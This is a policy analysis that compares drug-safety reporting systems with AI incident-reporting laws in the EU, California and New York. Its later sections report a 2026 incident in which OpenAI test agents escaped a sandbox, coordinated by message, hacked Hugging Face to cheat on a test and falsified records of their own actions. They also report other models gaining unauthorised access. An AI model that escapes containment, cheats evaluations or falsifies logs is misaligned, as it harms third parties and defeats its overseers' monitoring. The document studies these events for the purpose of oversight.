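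Another possible measure is how often reports meet their deadlines. In 2025, companies filed between 80% and 97% of their reports on time, depending on the deadline, and national authorities filed between 71% and 86%. Sending company reports straight to the centre therefore avoids going through the national authorities, which seem to be the slower of the two.

It is harder to establish whether regulators recognise dangers sooner. EMA's safety committee assessed 82 confirmed signals in 2017 and 114 in 2018, and the share that drew on EudraVigilance data rose from 63% to 79%. By 2025 the committee was assessing only 60 a year, although the database had grown much larger. These figures do not show how quickly signals were detected, and a fall could mean fewer new dangers, better screening or missed dangers.

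National specialists still do a substantial share of the analysis, now using the reports pooled in the central database. EMA monitors the drugs authorised for the whole EU, while national authorities divide up the rest, with a lead country for each of 1,695 substances. Of the 60 signals in 2025, EMA had validated 33 and the member states 27.

Having drug companies search the data as well achieved much less. From February 2018, EMA ran a pilot that required companies selling selected drugs to search EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signals. In almost eight years they sent 61 stand-alone notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. The EU ended the pilot in 2025. Companies could also raise a concern in their periodic safety reports or by applying to change a drug's label, so these counts don't include everything they noticed. Still, one confirmed signal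 is a small result for so much searching, especially since EMA was screening the same database.

Relying on one system has drawbacks. When EMA moved its data centres in December 2018, analysts temporarily could not get new data, and companies did not receive their monthly statistical report for November. Wide access also creates privacy risks. In 2022 EMA learned that companies had downloaded patients' case histories and sent them to American regulators without removing personal details. Some of these histories then appeared on the public website of the US vaccine-reporting system, according to EMA's *Letter to QPPVs International Transfer of ICSRs from EV and GDPR* (2022).

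### The American databases

American drug companies have long reported side effects to one national agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients can report to the FDA or to the company. The FDA divided reports by type of product instead of by territory. If a patient with a pacemaker collapsed after starting a new heart drug, the report about the drug went into one FDA database and the report about the pacemaker went into another.

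The FDA is merging these databases. It launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. The FDA's press release, *FDA Launches New Adverse Event Look-Up Tool*, describes a "patchwork of seven databases" that handled about six million reports a year. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. Medical devices, human food and tobacco were due to follow by the end of May, but that stage is on record only as a plan. An undated FDA page, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, still describes the consolidation as under way.

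Vaccine reporting is only partly merged into AEMS. AEMS displays the reports, but the FDA still manages the vaccine system jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency.

The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA expects to save $120 million over five years, roughly two thirds of their cost over that period. It also now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outside researchers can start examining them up to three months earlier. These changes don't affect who must report a problem or how soon, because drugs, devices and food each have their own reporting rules. The FDA has centralised storage and search, while the EU centralised filing in 2017, but neither reform addresses the problem of doctors who don't report at all.

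### The reactions nobody reports

Most side effects go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers looked for reactions themselves, for instance by following patients closely, and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

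Many serious drug reactions go unreported, not just minor ones such as headaches and upset stomachs. Hazell and Shakir found that family doctors failed to report a median of 80% of the more serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions. In the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions, the median was still 95%.

The 94% is a midpoint across very different studies, many of them decades old, and should not be used to scale up the counts in a current database. Later work suggests that no single figure could be right. *Empirical Estimation of Under-Reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) estimated how many people would be expected to have suffered known side effects of several drugs and compared this with the number of reports the FDA had received. For cholesterol-lowering statins, the share reported ranged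 from far below 1% to 44%, depending on the side effect. For some other drugs, the FDA had more reports than expected, which shows how rough such estimates are. *Evaluation of a simplified pharmacovigilance tool for general practitioners* (Trenque, Rabiaza and colleagues, 2024) still describes under-reporting as major. The hospital incident systems that WHO reviewed miss a share of incidents nearly as large as the 94%.

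Centralising the database cannot fix underreporting, because the obstacles arise before anyone writes a report. A doctor has to suspect that a drug caused a patient's rash, think the case worth reporting, and find the time. The patient may have several illnesses that could explain the rash. If the reaction is already on the drug's label, reporting it can seem pointless. The EU's 2017 reform changed what companies and authorities did with reports they already had, but it did not change these obstacles.

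Reports from European patients suggest that the channel itself matters little. They rose by 91% in 2018, to 172,762. EMA attributed the rise mainly to the new duty to pass on non-serious cases, and its *New EudraVigilance system improves reporting of side effects* also credits national publicity campaigns. By 2025 patient reports had fallen to 113,300. Britain's departure from the EU must explain some of the fall, but if a central database made patients more willing to report, the effect has not lasted.

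Asking for reports helps a little. The EU puts certain drugs, mostly new ones, on a list for additional monitoring and marks their leaflets with a black triangle, partly to encourage reporting. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, followed 11 substances for a year before and a year after they joined the list. Reports did not jump for any of them, though there was some gradual increase afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so this increase is hard to separate from the ordinary growth in a new drug's use. Trenque and colleagues instead tried to make reporting easier, addressing the point where most reports are lost, by offering a simplified tool to the 1,290 family doctors in western Normandy.

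Under-reporting does more damage because it is uneven. Doctors report far more about a new drug, or one in the news, than about an old one whose dangers are well known. If they reported 6% of the reactions to every drug, regulators could still compare drugs with each other.

### Sending the question to the data

Distributed data networks use records that hospitals and insurers already create for treatment and payment, so they don't rely on doctors to report side effects. The FDA runs one in the United States, called Sentinel, and EMA set up a European one, DARWIN EU, in 2022. An early Sentinel query shows how the method works and how it can go wrong.

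In October 2010 the FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner that competed with warfarin, a drug from the 1950s. Both can cause dangerous bleeding. The FDA soon received far more reports of bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin, and had to find out whether dabigatran caused more bleeding or doctors were just more likely to report it.

Reports could not settle this because they don't show how many patients took each drug without bleeding. The FDA therefore put the question to Sentinel's pilot network. The insurers and health systems in the network had already converted their records to a common data model, so "warfarin prescription" or "hospital admission for bleeding" was recorded the same way in each database. The coordinating centre wrote one program and sent it to all of them. It picked out patients with an irregular heartbeat who had newly started either drug, then counted their days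 of treatment and their hospital admissions for bleeding in the gut or brain. Each organisation ran the program and returned only totals.

The centre only had to add up the answers, which three FDA officials published in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013). Among about 10,600 people on dabigatran there were 16 cases of bleeding in the gut, or 1.6 per 100,000 days of treatment. Among about 43,500 on warfarin there were 160, or 3.5 per 100,000 days. Bleeding in the brain was also rarer on dabigatran. The large number of bleeding reports for dabigatran seemed to have come from doctors' interest in a new drug.

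That was only partly right. The query did not adjust for differences between the two groups, such as age or other illnesses. In 2014 the FDA announced the results of a larger study that did adjust for them, covering more than 134,000 older patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. It confirmed that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain but found that it caused more in the gut. The quick query had correctly shown that the reports exaggerated the danger, but its result for bleeding in the gut was backwards.

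DARWIN EU follows the same steps. EMA or a national regulator asks the question, and a coordination centre in Rotterdam writes the program. Agreeing on a format was a large part of the work. A review that EMA reported in 2018 had found many European health databases fragmented, inconsistent and opaque.

By early 2025 DARWIN EU could draw on about 30 data holders in 16 countries, with records on some 180 million patients. Sentinel's partners hold records on several hundred million past and present patients, although people who change insurer can be counted more than once. A Sentinel query that reuses a ready-made program can be finished in weeks. A study that needs its own design takes months, sometimes over a year, and DARWIN EU's studies generally take months. These times are short for medical research but long compared with the 15 days allowed for reporting a serious reaction.

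The networks therefore work best as a second step. Somebody must first suspect that a particular drug causes a particular harm, and that suspicion often starts with a report. European regulators still largely treat reports and the networks separately. In 2025 the working group that develops the EU's methods for detecting signals agreed unanimously to make combining the two sources a priority for future work.

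An AI authority could borrow this approach, for example by asking every developer how often its models had tried to switch off monitoring in the past month, without collecting the logs themselves. Developers would first need to record such attempts in the same way, which took the medical networks years to arrange. Unlike the insurers who answered the question about dabigatran, developers would be looking for faults in their own products.

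## Who must report AI incidents, and to whom

AI authorities cannot yet count on comparable logs from every developer, so the laws passed so far depend on companies to notice and report incidents. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. In the EU, who should receive a report depends on who built the system, what it does and where the harm occurred, while in the two American states it depends on who developed the model.

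### Three routes in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models that companies build many of these systems on. A system is "high-risk" if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage, or if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

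Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that built it, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If one hiring program wrongly rejects applicants in six countries because of their ethnicity, the provider must file six reports. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider that does not know where the incident happened should use the business location of the deployer, the organisation using the system.

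The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no action. Filing under Article 73 is therefore distributed, but one central body, the Commission, should learn of every report. The provider must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include overwriting training data and changing log files.

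The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising companies that make both a model and the product built on it. Under the new Article 75(1a), these companies must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the AI Office instead of the national authorities. A developer selling a hiring assistant built on its own model would file once, in Brussels, while a start-up selling a similar assistant built on the same model would file in every country where an incident occurred.

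The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Its authority over companies that make both a model and the product built on it has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems that are part of regulated products, manage critical infrastructure or are used in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions.

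Recitals 31 and 32 of the omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, explain this division of supervision. The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models, so having it also supervise the products built on them would make enforcement more coherent. It also already supervised the biggest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and lawmakers considered those platforms' capacity to cause "complex and large societal harms". National authorities kept the fields that already had specialised supervisors.

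The argument about models is the more persuasive of the two for incident reporting, because one office can compare failures across all of a developer's products. That office will not automatically learn of incidents involving other companies' products built on the same model, although national authorities should notify the Commission of them.

Information flows less well from the AI Office to national authorities. The Office must promptly pass a report to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If a developer with its European office in Dublin has an incident in Portugal, the AI Office sends the report to Ireland under Article 75(1a). A Portuguese authority that suspects the developer of breaking the law can ask the AI Office to look into it, but the Office has up to four months to say whether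 it will act.

Recital 32 allows Commission officials to use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

The remaining route, Article 55, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when developers use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Unlike the duty in Article 73, this one applies even if nobody has put the model to a high-risk use.

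### Deadlines

Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Most of these match the deadlines in Article 73, which also apply to reports under Article 75(1a).

| Event | High-risk systems (Articles 73 and 75(1a)) | Models with systemic risk (code of practice) |
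|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, affecting people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. In the European Union, the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and can send an incomplete report to meet the deadline. Signatories of the code send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They are also asked to report any related patterns they found in their monitoring, including near misses, so the AI Office might learn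 about more than the incident itself.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that has not signed must still report, but has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission has published a reporting template for these models too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance, like the similar protection in NIS2, covers only the act of reporting.

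The two-day limit could be very tight for a system used at a hospital or a bank. The draft guidance gives the deployer 24 hours to inform the provider, and if the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The two days may be over by then, because the Act allows the period to run, "where applicable", from the moment the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A hospital in this position would do best to send the authorities an incomplete report on the first day.

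### When the high-risk duties take effect

Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but sources describe its status differently. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists incident reporting as applicable since that date for AI in several kinds of regulated product. In May 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons included incident reporting among the duties for high-risk AI that lawmakers were about to delay.

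The wording supports Digital Policy Alert's reading. The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But Section 1 contains Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, a provider can plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. In practice, the relevant dates are therefore 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same applies to reports to the AI Office under Article 75(1a), which also concern high-risk systems.

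Deployers have a clearer case for waiting to report, because the omnibus postponed Section 3, which contains their duty to alert the provider and the authorities. So even if Article 73 already binds providers, the hospital or employer most likely to notice a failure has no duty under the AI Act to report it yet.

The Act will generally exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged triage program in 2029 without having to report its failures under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

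The omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities being set up late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. The authorities matter more for incident reporting, because companies cannot use a distributed channel until every country has an authority able to receive reports.

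The Commission's guidance is also unfinished, although the Act required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft that September, and Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft is now out of date because it assumes that makers of AI-controlled machinery will report under Article 73, but the omnibus has moved machinery to a separate regime.

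None of this affects Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. For now, reporting on the most capable models is the only part of the EU's system clearly in operation.

The EU's central reporting channel had a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes how the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission therefore still lacked some basic facts months after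 the first news. Uuk also summarises an open letter that urged the EU to develop its own capacity to check what developers declare.

### Sectors with their own channels

In several sectors, other EU laws take precedence over Article 73 so that companies do not have to report the same harm twice. As a result, AI authorities may never learn of some of the most serious failures.

For example, if diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death to the medical device authority, normally within 10 days. The manufacturer is required to use the AI Act's channel only for breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, such as when the software repeatedly performs worse for one ethnic group.

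For the uses in Annex III, Article 73 makes a similar exception for providers already subject to equivalent reporting duties. The draft guidance applies this exception to financial companies covered by DORA, the EU's digital resilience law. The draft also applies the exception to systems that manage electricity, water, gas and road traffic, because NIS2 and a directive on the resilience of critical entities already require reports of disruptions. It gives the example of an AI system that decides which districts lose power during a shortage. The provider would report discrimination to the AI authority if the system systematically cut off poorer areas, but would report only to the cybersecurity or infrastructure authorities if it blacked out a whole city.

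This reading seems too broad. Article 73 limits the exception to providers that have equivalent duties, but infrastructure laws mainly bind the organisations that operate the infrastructure. Suppose a software company sells the load-shedding system to a power company. Under this reading, the software company would not have to report the blackout under the AI Act, although it knows the most about the software. The report would come from the power company, which may know little about it. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the draft's earlier advice that an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

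Cars, aircraft and ships have their own safety laws and are outside Article 73. Machinery is now outside it too, but the Commission must add reporting rules modelled on Article 73 to machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Makers of lifts and toys may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the law for their product. The omnibus lets the Commission remove some overlapping duties for such products, but not those in Article 73.

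### State laws in the United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police or a public safety agency rather than the Office of Emergency Services.

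New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days, but its period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that discovers odd behaviour on 1 March and spends three weeks establishing what happened could therefore miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

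Reports in California go to the state's emergency office, which coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes and leaves it to the attorney general to seek penalties. In New York they go to the financial regulator, which already receives reports of cyberattacks from banks and insurers within 72 hours and is used to examining companies in detail. If developers confide more in agencies that cannot punish them, as Wei and Heim's cases suggest, California may get franker reports. New York may be better able to judge whether a report is complete.

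California exempts the reports from its public records law. The emergency office can forward them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't have to, so a federal agency might receive all of them or none. Before forwarding a report, the office must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, it will publish an annual summary without naming companies.

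SB 53 also allows federal rules to substitute for the state reporting requirement. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer then satisfies the state requirement by declaring that it intends to follow the designated rules, even if they don't require it to send anything to California. This would reduce duplicate filing, but the state could stop receiving incident reports directly.

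Illinois's law, SB 315, also uses the term "critical safety incident". None of the three laws creates a shared database for the states.

### Federal plans and the channel to China

No federal law yet requires frontier model developers to report dangerous behaviour, so California has nothing obvious to designate. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The deadlines Reuters reported in December concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. Auditors may come across incidents, but that does not mean anyone has to tell the government about them.

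Three major proposals are before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and none would override stronger state laws. A federal reporting channel built on these bills would therefore probably give companies an additional agency to report to, unless states agreed to accept federal reports instead. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see incidents directly, making the government less dependent on companies' decisions to report.

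The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, Axios reported. Each government can share only what it knows, so the US government would have to learn of an American developer's incident from the company, its own agencies or a US state before it could warn China.

### One AI agent and three hospitals

Suppose an American developer sells an agent, built on its own frontier model, that decides how urgently emergency patients need care and updates their records. A company uses it at its hospitals in Antwerp, Rotterdam and San Diego. At 6 a.m. one Monday, the agent deletes thousands of patient files and their backups at all three hospitals while merging duplicate records. The emergency departments stop admitting patients. In Antwerp, a man dies on the way to another hospital.

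The table rests on four assumptions: staff identify the cause immediately, the agent is not a medical device, the hospitals are critical infrastructure, and California and New York would both count the event as a critical safety incident. The two-day limit applies because the draft guidance lists the permanent loss of patient records as an example of an irreversible disruption.

| Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Binding in December 2026? |
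|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp and Rotterdam hospitals | Each country's CSIRT or cybersecurity regulator, under NIS2 | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the notification | Yes |
| Antwerp and Rotterdam hospitals | Each country's data protection authority, under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR | 72 hours | Yes |
| Antwerp and Rotterdam hospitals | The developer, then any importer or distributor and each country's market surveillance authority, under the AI Act | Immediately; the draft guidance allows 24 hours | No, from December 2027 |
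| Developer, as provider of the agent | AI Office, under Article 75(1a) | 2 days | Doubtful before December 2027 |
| Developer, as provider of the model | AI Office, under Article 55 | 2 days under the code; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Yes |
| San Diego hospital | California's public health department and the local health officer, under hospital licensing rules | As soon as reasonably practical | Yes |
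| San Diego hospital | CISA, under CIRCIA | 72 hours | No, the final rule is pending |
| Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes |
| Developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No, from January 2027 |

Once every rule applies, twelve public bodies will be entitled to a report, up from eight today. NIS2 applies even though no attacker was involved, because it covers any event that compromises the availability or integrity of data. The GDPR applies because accidentally destroying personal data counts as a breach even if nobody steals it. If Belgium or the Netherlands has designated a hospital as a critical entity, the directive on critical entities might also require notification within 24 hours.

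New York is on the list, although none of the hospitals is there, because the state laws apply to the developer and its models. For the same reason, the report to California would be due even without the San Diego hospital. Under the EU's Article 73, by contrast, where to report depends on where the incident occurred.

The first recipients in Europe are cybersecurity specialists, who may know a lot about restoring records but little about why an AI agent deleted them. NIS2, adopted before the AI Act, does not require them to forward the report to the AI Office. The Office should learn of the incident from the developer by Wednesday morning, if the developer knows by then. But no AI law currently requires the hospitals to tell it, and the developer may at first hear only that a customer has lost some files.

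California's emergency office might not receive its full report until two weeks after the AI Office does. It can pass the report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not create any link with the EU. Only the developer is certain to know about every report it has filed, and it may never see the hospitals' reports.

The reporting duties change if another company made the agent. If a Belgian start-up had built it on the American developer's model, the start-up would report under Article 73 to the Belgian and Dutch market surveillance authorities, and each would notify the Commission. The developer would still have to report to the AI Office if it learned that its model had contributed to the incident. If the agent were a medical device, its manufacturer would report the death to the Belgian medical device authority, and would report to the AI authorities only if the incident had also breached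 fundamental rights. The AI Office could therefore learn of the same deleted files and death within two days, later through national authorities, or not at all.

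## Reporting thresholds and the AI escapes of 2026

In the hospital example, the event is reportable in California because a man died in Antwerp. If he had survived and nobody else had been hurt, the developer would probably not have had to report it to the state, however many patient files its agent had deleted. A real case exposed this gap in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the state's reporting law did not cover the attack.

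### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and was running the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and others on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents attacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

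The table combines dates from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with those in a later technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI, which saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
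| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders, who shut the service down; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose | The public and law enforcement |
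| 20 July | The two companies compare notes and find that they are investigating the same attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. By the time it connected them to the attack, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

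OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". When the internal service failed in July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that agents were exchanging messages, or did not see why it mattered, although another team had noticed such messages in May. A company cannot report an incident to an outside authority until it has pieced together what happened. OpenAI has since centralised its incident response, and in September it announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

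After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in three incidents. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. In early September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents.

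In October, Anthropic reported that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

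Matias and Zhang observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that developers had not previously discovered or disclosed the incidents that came to light after OpenAI's announcement. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so it never begins for incidents in old logs that the developer never checks.

### An outside investigation with agreed limits

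OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked unpaid at OpenAI's premises for six days, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

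The researchers' account is the best independent evidence on the incident, but it covers only 26 June to 13 July and leaves out the activity in May. They also agreed not to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The investigation therefore could not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests sooner, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that voluntary investigations like this one have produced concrete safety lessons, but argues that current reporting rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations. METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

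### The four categories of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares them with the facts known in late July.

| Category in SB 53 | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
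| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage | No, the damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, although OpenAI had arguably lost control |
| Deception of the developer by a frontier model, under certain conditions | Disputed |

An incident must meet three conditions to fall into the fourth category. First, the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsified passages. When the agents gave a motive in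 their written reasoning, it was always to fool the program that scored the test, never people.

A developer could therefore argue that its agents had deceived only a scoring program. That defence seems weak, because staff rely on transcripts to find out what agents did, and a false entry misleads them whatever its purpose. However, the law does not specify whether a scoring program counts as one of the developer's "controls".

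Second, the deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, which fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking against assigned targets and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

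Third, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But this part of the definition concerns risk, not harm, and SB 53's possible causes of a catastrophe include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its announcement. An official who wanted the report would have had a reasonable argument for demanding it.

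California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the local news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

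This is sensible as a general principle, since the state would learn little about AI from a report that criminals had broken into a developer's payroll system. In this case, though, the developer's own models were the attackers. In the remarks Mission Local quoted, neither official explained which part of the fourth category the attack failed to meet. The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, and left out deception, the only category that might have applied.

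Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the definition is that a company may need a long investigation to establish whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has risen, when a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The definition also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. Legislators wrote in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that timely reports would help the government respond if models developed dangerous new capabilities, but three of the four categories apply only after somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous.

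Sharing this definition with New York and Illinois spares developers from interpreting three different tests, but it gives all three states the same gap.

### Reports under other laws

OpenAI's notification to the EU authorities is not public, so outsiders cannot check when OpenAI sent it, what it contained or whether OpenAI thought the AI Act required it. Bastians and Herbosch's view that the incident was reportable is easier to defend because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and prototyping before release, so OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident if the prototype had acted alone.

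Under NIS2 and the GDPR, the duty to report would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face, as the victim. NIS2 covers cloud providers and similar businesses, so whether it applied would depend on Hugging Face's size, its presence in the EU and how regulators classify its services. The GDPR would require a notification if the agents had obtained personal data and this was likely to put people at risk. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data. OpenAI later reported that agents had also reached Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, which probably contained personal details. It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face notified a cybersecurity or data protection authority. Companies usually make such notifications in confidence, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence either way.

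In the United States, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. CIRCIA could not apply because its final rule was still pending. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

OpenAI could also have sent the emergency office a voluntary report. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

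### What a different recipient could have changed

California already had a single recipient for these reports, and that made no difference. Under the same definition, a federal agency or a shared portal would have been entitled to no more information. OpenAI's notification in Europe can't be credited to the EU's central channel either, because the EU has a different trigger as well as a different recipient, and OpenAI may have notified out of caution.

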